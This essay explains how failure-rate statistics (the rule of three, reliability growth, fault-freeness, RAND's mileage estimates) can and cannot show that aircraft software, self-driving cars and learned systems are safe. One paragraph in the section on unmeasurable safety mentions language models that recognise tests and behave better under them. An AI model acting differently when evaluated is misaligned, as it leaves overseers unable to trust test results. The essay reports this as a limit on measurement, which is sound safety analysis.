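# Arguing from measured failure rates that a learned system is safe, and where the argument fails

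## What a failure rate can and cannot show

Engineers often argue that a machine is safe because it has run for a long time and has seldom failed. Surgeons make the same argument about an operation, carmakers about a self-driving car and AI companies about a chatbot. The argument is a statistical inference from what happened over a known amount of past use to what to expect from future use. People who study safety-critical software have worked out in some detail when that inference holds.

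The argument matters more for learned systems, and is harder to make. Learned systems, such as image recognisers and language models, get their behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell what such a system will do by reading it line by line, so a developer who wants to show that it is safe relies heavily on its measured failure rate.

### Counting failures

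*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines a failure as any discrepancy between a system's actual output and the correct output. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as crashes per million miles. The exposure is the amount of use that the count covers.

The right unit for a failure rate depends on how the system is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, prefer a rate over time for equipment that constantly controls something dangerous, and a rate per demand for equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. For flight controls they suggest counting per flight, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing, and extra hours of cruising add little risk.

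A failure rate also depends on how the system is used. The operational profile is the set of situations the system encounters in use and how often each occurs. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of operating systems, whose profiles differ so much between users that the same software can seem dependable at one site and unreliable at another.

Dividing failures by exposure gives an estimate of the failure rate. When there have been no failures, the estimate is zero, which is rarely credible. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned fellow surgeons against trusting such estimates in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when keyhole surgery was booming and some surgeons claimed series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. A series with no failures does provide an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible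 with the data at a stated confidence, usually 95%.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial (a flight, an operation, a conversation) fails with the same probability p, whatever happened in the trials before it. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of n trials would happen only 5% of the time:

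(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 operations without a complication, for example, the risk of one could still be as high as 3%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for series of more than 30. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

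"Confidence" here means only that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The true rate may well be far below 3/n, or zero, and we can't tell which from this run alone.

One failure in n trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The chance of seeing at most one failure is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). For small p this is close to e^(−x)(1 + x), where x = np, and it falls to 0.05 when x is about 4.74. Cook (2023), in *First time seeing a rare event*, gets almost the same upper limit from a two-sided Bayesian interval, which runs from 0.1/n to 4.7/n. In his example, someone who has seen one two-tailed dog among 100,000 dogs should estimate the rate at between 1 and 47 in a million.

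The same reasoning covers any number of failures, and StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval* describes how statistical software computes the exact limits. Some values for the one-sided 95% bound:

| Failures in n trials | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 1/n | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 2/n | 6.3/n |
| 5 | 5/n | 10.5/n |
| 10 | 10/n | 17.0/n |

The bound is almost five times the estimate with one failure and less than twice the estimate with ten, so people who want to measure a rate precisely prefer to count events that happen fairly often.

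### What 3,000 clean trials leave open

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 3/3,000, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 remains possible. The tables in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) likewise show that a claim of fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 demands requires 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%.

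If people use the released system a million times, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which the tests did not rule out, would produce 1,000 failures. To support the claim that a million uses will produce no more than one failure on average, the developer would have needed three million trials without a failure, three times the number of uses the claim covers.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a certain period without failing should give even odds that it will run for another period of the same length without failing. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). Applying the same formula to trials instead of hours, 3,000 trials without a failure would leave about a 0.3% chance of getting through a million further uses without one.

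Developers almost always have other evidence, such as how they built the system, what they inspected and how similar products have fared. That knowledge can justify a stronger claim, but the claim then rests mostly on that knowledge rather than on testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to establish a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the target, the assessor essentially has to believe that it does before the test begins.

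### Four assumptions

All of this arithmetic rests on four assumptions:

- The trials are independent of one another. Otherwise a thousand trials may contain no more information than a handful, or earlier trials may themselves bring on a later failure.
- The trials come from the operational profile. If they come from some other mix of situations, the bound describes the test and the rate in real use stays unknown.
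- The system does not change. Once it does, the record describes a system that is no longer in service.
- Somebody notices every failure. When failures slip past, the true rate is higher than the count suggests, and a judge who misses half of them doubles the real bound.

Ladkin and Littlewood report, from conversations with assessors, that many developers simply "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and read off a safety level. They think this generally will not work. They want the safety case to include the evidence for the assumptions. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

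Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think real software meets the conditions so seldom that the whole method misleads. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter at every run. When the counter passes its maximum of 65,535, it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. After 65,535 correct runs in a row, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 22,000, but the next run is certain to fail. Another imaginary program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it would fail the next day.

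Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that neither program counts against the method. The runs of the counter program are not independent, because each run affects the next. An engineer who wants independent trials resets the program to a known state before each run. (By the same logic, the natural trial for a chatbot is a whole conversation, since each reply depends on the ones before it.) In the leap-year program, the date is an input, and the method usually gives no confidence about inputs that the program has never received. Ladkin compares a manufacturer who tests coins indoors in summer with a customer who plans to toss them in a windy beer garden on winter evenings. The manufacturer's figures hold for tosses under the test conditions, and somebody has to work out which conditions affect a coin toss.

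Ladkin seems to be right on the formal point, but his answer concedes much of what worries Daniels and Tudor, because it requires someone to know beforehand what the system depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not use satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those on record, and that "similar" is not good enough, since one unforeseen input that puts a program into its maintenance mode can defeat an otherwise perfect match. They say it is a mystery to them how anyone could demonstrate such a match for an operating system with a hundred million failure-free hours in its logs. Researchers on learned systems call this problem distribution shift, a difference between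 the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use.

Strictly, the count of failure-free hours starts again from zero after any change to a program, including a repair. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that ran as long but failed ten times and was repaired each time. Neither has a known defect at the end, but the repaired program probably has more undiscovered ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that any repair may introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one. Restarting the count is a problem for learned systems because developers update them often, and retraining can alter behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update.

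Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, accepts that the bound's assumptions of an unchanging system in unchanging use are normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful because it shows what the evidence could support under the best possible conditions. If a company's test miles are too few to back its claim even then, the claim fails, and nobody needs to argue about the assumptions. The rule of three is much better at exposing overconfidence than at establishing safety, because a claim that passes still needs further support.

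### When safety cannot be measured directly

To count failures, someone must also be able to recognise one. For simple equipment this is easy enough. Ladkin describes an idealised reactor shutdown device that must issue the shutdown command if its single input line stays high for a set period. That requirement is close to a full specification, and anyone can check the device against it.

No document gives the correct output for each input to a learned system. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the program until the outputs fit the examples or earn good ratings. Developers train systems this way because they cannot write down the rule for a correct output. No one can list every way a pedestrian might look to a camera, or state the right reply to everything a person might type to a chatbot. The training examples stand in for the rule, but they cover a tiny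 part of what the system will meet and don't determine what it should do elsewhere. Testers must therefore rely on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Strigini and Littlewood, who use the older term "oracle", admit that even for conventional software the judge sometimes raises false alarms and sometimes misses failures.

There are three separate reasons why safety may escape direct measurement, and more testing helps with only one of them.

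The harm may be too rare to count before release. In the extreme case, called ultra-high reliability, the required failure rate is so low that testing alone could not confirm it in any practical time. An example is the one failure in a billion hours that regulators associate with flight-control software. More exposure would help if testers could get it, and simulation on cheap computers supplies some. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once the number of tests is no longer the obstacle, the remaining doubt is whether the test set-up and the judge can be trusted. Testers may also use a proxy measure, counting a frequent event in place of the rare harm, but then they have to show that the two are correlated.

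Sometimes nobody can reliably tell a good output from a bad one. A chatbot's medical advice may read well but be wrong in a way that only a specialist would catch, and specialists may disagree. Having the same judge review more conversations narrows the statistical uncertainty around the measured failure rate, but does not correct the error introduced by the judge's mistakes.

Finally, the system may act differently under test. Some language models show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its trials do not come from the operational profile, however faithfully the testers copy real users' questions. Even with a perfect judge and unlimited exposure, the testers would learn only how often the model fails in tests.

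## Flight-control software and the target of one failure in a billion hours

On a modern airliner, the pilot's controls often have no direct mechanical link to the wings and tail. Software turns the pilot's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces. A badly wrong command close to the ground could kill everyone on board, so regulators want a failure rate lower than any practical test could confirm. Engineers have argued since at least the early 1990s about how anyone could know that the software achieves it.

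### Where the number comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's current guidance for makers of large aircraft, every catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". This means that nobody expects it to happen during the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type, and that its average probability is about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. In the month it issued this guidance, the FAA also amended the accompanying regulation with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), to standardise how manufacturers assess aircraft systems, including flight controls.

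The target of one failure in a billion hours goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of them. They therefore wanted the systems of a new aircraft to cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which was impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways, and allowed each an equal share of the total, which is 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

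A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any one aircraft will fly, but regulators certify a type, and the aircraft of a successful type together fly many hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. (The calculation implies about 100 million flight hours, or some nine hours a day for each aircraft.) Many other systems could also bring an aircraft down. If all of the hundred assumed failures occurred at exactly the maximum allowed rate, the same fleet would have an average of ten catastrophes over that period. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the requirement is not unreasonable.

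Other industries have set similar targets. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini observe that some of these targets were getting stricter without matching progress in how to check whether systems met them. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand. Twenty years later, the proposed British version of a newer reactor, the EPR, needed 10⁻⁹.

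### A test lasting 114 years

By the rule of three, a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 95% confidence requires three billion hours without a failure. That is thirty times the hours a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli asked how long testers would have to wait to see even one failure. Their target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) hours, or about 10¹⁰ hours, before it fails. If testers run n copies side by side, the expected wait for the first failure is about 10¹⁰/n hours.

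| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive equipment, and that a single failure would give a very poor estimate anyway.

Mechanical engineers can often shorten a test by making it harsher. If a part survives twice its normal load, they can infer that it will last a long time under normal load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this does not work for software, because software fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events and there is usually no single stress that a tester can increase.

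Testers can also run through the inputs faster than they would arrive in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that this could work for a system that receives one input a day, with an expected test time of 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls take in ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Testing also includes checking each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

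### Extrapolating from repaired bugs

When a program fails in testing, its developers normally repair it. If failures become rarer in a regular way as repairs accumulate, engineers could extend the trend to predict the latest version's failure rate without testing that version for long. Reliability growth models are formulas for making this prediction.

Butler and Finelli tried the idea on a program called A1, from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. Over six recorded stages of repair, the probability that A1 failed on a given input fell from 98% to 0.077%. The logarithm of that probability fell roughly along a straight line,

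ln p = 0.236 − 1.415k,

where k is the stage. Each repair therefore cut the failure probability by a factor of about four.

A ten-hour flight at ten inputs a second contains 360,000 inputs, so a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line holds, A1 meets that target once its developers have removed 23 bugs. But they must see a bug cause a failure before they can remove it, and the 23rd would cause one only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

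So the model lets the testers skip only the wait for the next failure after the final repair. To skip it, they must trust that a line fitted to six points still holds at failure probabilities nearly 300 billion times lower than any in the data.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowdown in a real product, a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate, at various points in the testing, the mean time to the next failure:

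| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 393 | 32 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896 | 63 |

Between the 40th and the 120th failure, total test time grew almost ninefold, but the mean time to failure only tripled. Littlewood and Strigini saw this pattern consistently in their work. They think it occurs because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so developers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In some such systems, reliability eventually levelled off because a further repair was as likely to do harm as good.

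### Three programs and a vote

Aircraft designers protect against broken hardware by installing several copies of a component. Similarly, three teams could write the same program separately, and the aircraft could run all three versions and follow the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testing each version to one in a million is feasible, and the combined failure rate can then be calculated by multiplication.

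The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. If one team's program fails on an input, the next team's program is more likely to fail on it too.

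Testing cannot show whether very reliable versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would probably contain no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate was over 300 times higher. Littlewood and Strigini accept that separate versions improve reliability, but nobody can measure an improvement as large as the target requires.

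### How much the assessor believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, to show how much of an assessor's confidence in a claimed rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour must come from sources other than the test.

Suppose the software fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. If the assessor knew λ, the chance of a further t hours without failure would be e^(−λt). Since the assessor does not know it, Littlewood and Strigini represent his or her beliefs about λ by a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and b. Roughly speaking, the belief is as strong as if the assessor had already seen a failures in b hours. A test of t₀ hours without failure changes b to b + t₀ and leaves a as it was. Averaging e^(−λt) over the updated belief gives

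P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

To represent an assessor with no prior knowledge, they treat every value of λ as equally likely. This means setting a = 1 and b = 0, which reduces the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t) and gives the even odds mentioned earlier when t equals t₀. An assessor who wants even odds that the system will survive a billion hours must therefore first observe a billion hours without a failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours of flight tests, the same assessor should put the chance that a fleet completes 100 million hours without a failure at about 1 in 100,000.

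Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is unrealistic. The general formula can also be applied to the earlier example of an assessor who tests software for 1,000 hours and wants a 50% chance that it will then last a million. A prior belief with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 gives this result. Setting t₀ = 0 shows that, before the test, the assessor already gave the software a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised that to 50%. With another pair of values that also gives 50% after the test, the chance beforehand is 49.9%.

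Littlewood and Strigini argue that replacing the gamma distribution, or representing ignorance differently, cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They add that classical statistics generally gives answers within a factor of ten of theirs unless the prior belief is extremely strong. The open question is whether an assessor can have good grounds for such a strong belief.

### Confidence that there are no faults

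Regulators do not ask for a statistical test. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex, integrated systems, so it lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a process of checking that the requirements are right and that the design meets them. The more serious the possible harm, the more checking the FAA expects. It also does not accept 10⁻⁹ as sufficient by itself. Designers must assume that any single component can fail, however unlikely, and show that the aircraft survives.

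For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for those at the lowest of its four graded levels. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini sharply criticized an earlier version. As they read it, the standard required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that software met it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". Good practice may well reduce the number of faults, but no one had shown that a given set of practices leads to a given failure rate.

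Both men later helped develop a defence of the practice. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini start from the fact that most of the checks examine documents and code rather than run the program. Nobody expects these checks to find faults at that late stage, and if they did, the whole development process would be in doubt. The checks are valuable because they make people more confident that the program has no faults at all.

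Let p_nf be the probability that the software has no faults that could cause a catastrophe, and let p_F be the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have such faults. Software without faults survives every flight. Software with faults survives n independent flights with probability (1 − p_F)^n. Putting the two cases together,

P(survive n flights) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F)^n.

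The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. It puts a floor under the probability of survival, however long the fleet flies. Suppose p_nf is 0.99 and that faulty software would fail on one flight in 10,000:

| Flights | Chance of no failure, p_nf = 0.99 | Chance of no failure, p_nf = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.37% | 36.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.00% | practically zero |
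| 100,000,000 | 99.00% | practically zero |

An assessor who is 99% sure that the software has no dangerous faults can therefore be 99% sure that it will cause no catastrophe in the life of the fleet, without having to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The remaining 1% still matters, because the public would hardly accept an aircraft with a 1% chance of containing software that crashes it every few months. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, therefore combine the probability that the software has no faults (p_nf) with its record of use. They show that an assessor can calculate the prediction for the worst case, without estimating how unreliable faulty software might be. For p_nf = 0.99, their formula gives at least a 99.7% chance that a record of failure-free flights will be followed by another of the same length, compared with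 50% for an assessor who starts from ignorance.

Rushby and colleagues use this to explain how certification can work when flight tests supply perhaps 1,000 flights and the aircraft type may eventually make a hundred million or more. At first the regulator needs confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft are in service. If there are no failures in that time, the added flight experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

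The argument depends on the value of p_nf, and there is little evidence for that value. One source is the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, someone with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 0.99, a company would need 98 successful projects in a row, all similar to the new one. It would also have to know that those 98 programs were free of faults, but it can only observe that they have not failed yet. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry still did not collect the relevant data, such as how often a property that someone had "proved" of a program turned out to be false.

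Rushby and colleagues present their account as a theory, which they propose to test by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail, and by counting how many systems in service have never failed. So the formula shows that current certification could be rational, but not that p_nf is 0.99 for any particular aircraft.

### When the system is known to make errors

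Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a single failure shows the software has a fault, so p_nf drops to zero and the floor is lost. They regard this as a strength of the method because engineers react in the same way. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers take it out of service, find the fault and correct it. The corrected program is a new product, and the assessor can make a new argument that it has no faults.

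The developers of a learned system usually can't make that argument even once. An image recogniser that mislabels one picture in a hundred has p_nf = 0 from the day of its first test. Retraining may lower its error rate, but nobody expects the retrained version to make no errors, so there is no new claim of faultlessness to replace the old one. The formula reduces to

P(survive n uses) = (1 − p_F)^n,

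which falls towards zero as use continues. If the system fails once in a million uses, it has a 37% chance of getting through a million uses and a 0.005% chance of getting through ten million. For a 99% chance of getting through a million, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing that at 95% confidence would take 300 million trials without a failure.

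Two things might restore part of the floor. First, Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that would violate a safety requirement, and many mistakes by a learned system are harmless. Second, a designer could put a simple conventional program between the learned system and the outside world to block any dangerous command. If that program were simple enough to check thoroughly, the assessor could claim a high p_nf for it, even though the learned system would still make errors. Someone would have to specify which commands are dangerous, which may be possible for the angle of a control surface but is much harder when the danger depends on whether a shape in a camera image is a pedestrian.

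Strigini and Povyakalo also allow for software that is "quasi-fault-free", with a failure probability very close to zero. The floor then falls with continued use, but slowly enough to be useful if the probability is so small that failure is unlikely over all the uses ahead. Their evidence for such a small probability comes from similar earlier products that passed stringent scrutiny and then ran for a long time without failing. Makers of learned systems would need a comparable history, which a model that makes visible errors in testing does not provide.

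## How many miles a self-driving car must be tested

A self-driving car relies on learned software to recognise what is around it, so its makers cannot plausibly claim that the software never makes mistakes. They can instead offer their cars' driving record. By 2016 developers were presenting test results to the US Congress, and Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles it would take to show that such cars are as safe as human drivers.

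### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treat every mile as an independent trial. By the formula behind the rule of three, the number of miles without a death needed to show, at 95% confidence, that self-driving cars do no worse is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

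A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need to drive for about 12.5 years without a single death.

Self-driving cars will sometimes kill people, so Kalra and Paddock also ask how many miles it would take to measure their death rate to within 20%. A count of x deaths varies randomly by about √x, so a 95% interval extends 1.96√x on each side. For that to be 20% of the count, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. Cars that kill people at the same rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause that many deaths.

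The table gives the distances for deaths and for two more common events, with the time a fleet of 100 cars would need.

| What the test should show at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
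| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A car that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the test if it is driven the distances in the last row. With 5 billion miles, it would have only a 50% chance of showing that it causes fewer deaths.

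A small improvement takes far longer to demonstrate than a large one. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths, and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 99. Random variation in a count of that size is about 10, so a gap of 25 stands out. Cars that are only 5% safer would cause about 117 deaths over the same distance, and nobody could tell a gap of 6 or 7 from chance. Driving further helps only slowly, because the gap grows in proportion to the miles while the random variation grows with their square root. If H is the human rate and A is the improvement as a fraction, Kalra and Paddock's formula comes to

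n = 6.19 × (1 − A) / (A²H).

Halving a small improvement therefore roughly quadruples the distance:

| Improvement | Miles needed | Years for 100 cars | Deaths at the human rate | Deaths at the cars' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 52 | 12 | 6 |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 518 | 124 | 99 |
| 10% | 51 billion | 2,300 | 557 | 501 |
| 5% | 215 billion | 9,800 | 2,350 | 2,230 |

(The top row is rough, because the formula relies on an approximation meant for counts above 30.)

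Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, since they treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. By 2022 it had risen to about 1.34, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the 2022 rate, the minimum distance drops to about 224 million miles, so a car could pass with less testing because the human death rate had risen.

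Carmakers do similar calculations for simpler systems. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that can arise when nothing in the car is broken, includes an example for automatic emergency brakes. The example requires that false alarms trigger the brakes no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, which are much more common than deaths. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals for shortening such road tests. They found substantial shortcomings in every proposal and no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads.

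### One changed line of code

All these figures assume that the car stays the same throughout the test. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that this makes the approach infeasible. They estimate that human drivers cause one death per million hours of driving, and they think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one death per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. If a developer then changes a single line of the planning software, they say, testing must start over, because the change may have introduced a new failure.

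Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' estimate of 30 billion miles is, if anything, too low. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require three times that distance, or 90 billion miles. They also warn that a company could build up "low value" miles on empty roads. Such miles do not match the operational profile of a car that will drive in traffic.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes replacing mile counts with a mathematical definition of careful driving, based on the legal duty of care, and a proof that the planning software keeps to it. Testers would then mainly have to measure sensing errors, for which Mobileye expects to need only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. That estimate assumes that at least two independent subsystems detect each object. As with flight-control software, though, no feasible test can show that very reliable subsystems fail independently.

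### Better than a human, or not much worse

In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, Brad Templeton complains that journalists and commentators have misread the RAND study as proof that testing is futile, when it concluded only that road testing is not enough by itself. He also thinks the study sets the wrong goal, because a regulator needs only good reason to think that a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, not proof that it is 10% safer.

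Templeton compares self-driving cars with teenagers, who get a licence after a very basic test. He calculates that an average driver goes 40 to 50 years between accidents reported to the police, so no driving test could measure a teenager's accident rate. Society lets teenagers drive and takes away their licences if they do badly enough. Templeton would similarly have companies test self-driving cars on closed tracks, in simulation and with safety drivers, then release them to customers, watch them closely and withdraw them if accidents became too frequent.

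Kalra and Paddock agree that a test for "not much worse" might need fewer miles. If regulators would accept a death rate up to 50% above the human rate, and the cars are actually 20% safer than people, the same formula gives about 930 million miles instead of 11 billion. Driving that far would still take 100 cars more than 40 years, so Templeton's proposal depends mostly on releasing the cars before the evidence is complete. The comparison with teenagers is also imperfect, because people can roughly predict how a new teenage driver will perform from the millions who have driven before. A new type of car has no such history, and every car of that type may share the same fault.

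In December 2025, on the engineers' mailing list mentioned earlier, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before anyone allows its cars to operate in large numbers. He added that aviation regulators can see in retrospect that most large airliners have been safe, but when they certify a new type they have to judge whether it will be one of the rare exceptions.

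Strigini values the RAND calculation as a best-case check, because people still claim high levels of safety on far less evidence than it requires. Jones's fleet would reach the required distance sooner, but 100,000 cars would already be on the road while the evidence was being collected. Strigini mentions another RAND report that favoured rapid adoption anyway, so that self-driving cars would make the roads much safer sooner. That raises the ethical question of how much risk today's road users should bear for the benefit of future ones.

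### Starting from a partial belief

The RAND calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. Strigini points out that any developer would take many precautions that give some confidence in the car before it reaches the road. Bayesian statistics can combine that confidence with the test miles, but it normally needs a full prior distribution, which specifies how likely each possible failure rate is. An engineer may be able to justify only a statement such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this figure". Statisticians often fill in the rest with a convenient curve, and when a test produces few or no failures, that arbitrary choice can determine the result.

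Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the arbitrary choice by assuming the worst about everything the engineer did not state. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu et al., 2019) adapted the method to self-driving cars, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) extended it.

The assessor begins with a partial prior, for example 90% confidence (θ = 0.9) that the car's death rate is no higher than ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, one hundredth of the human rate. This confidence might come from simulation, or from a simple conventional safety monitor that can stop the car and that engineers can check thoroughly. The assessor also assumes a minimum death rate of one per 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

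Infinitely many full priors fit these statements, so the next step is to find the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. Suppose the claim is that the car is no more deadly than a human driver, so the rate is at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and that nobody dies in the test. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior allows only two rates. It puts the favourable 90% at ε, the highest rate that meets the engineers' target, and the other 10% at p or just above it, where a car that barely misses the claim has the best chance of completing the test without a death.

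Finally, the assessor updates this worst prior with the test miles. After n miles without a death,

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In other words, n clean miles multiply the odds in favour of the claim by about e^((p − ε)n). The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. That takes ln(19/9) / (p − ε), or 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence would need 476 million. The formula gives these distances for other starting points:

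| Confidence before the test that the car meets the target | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
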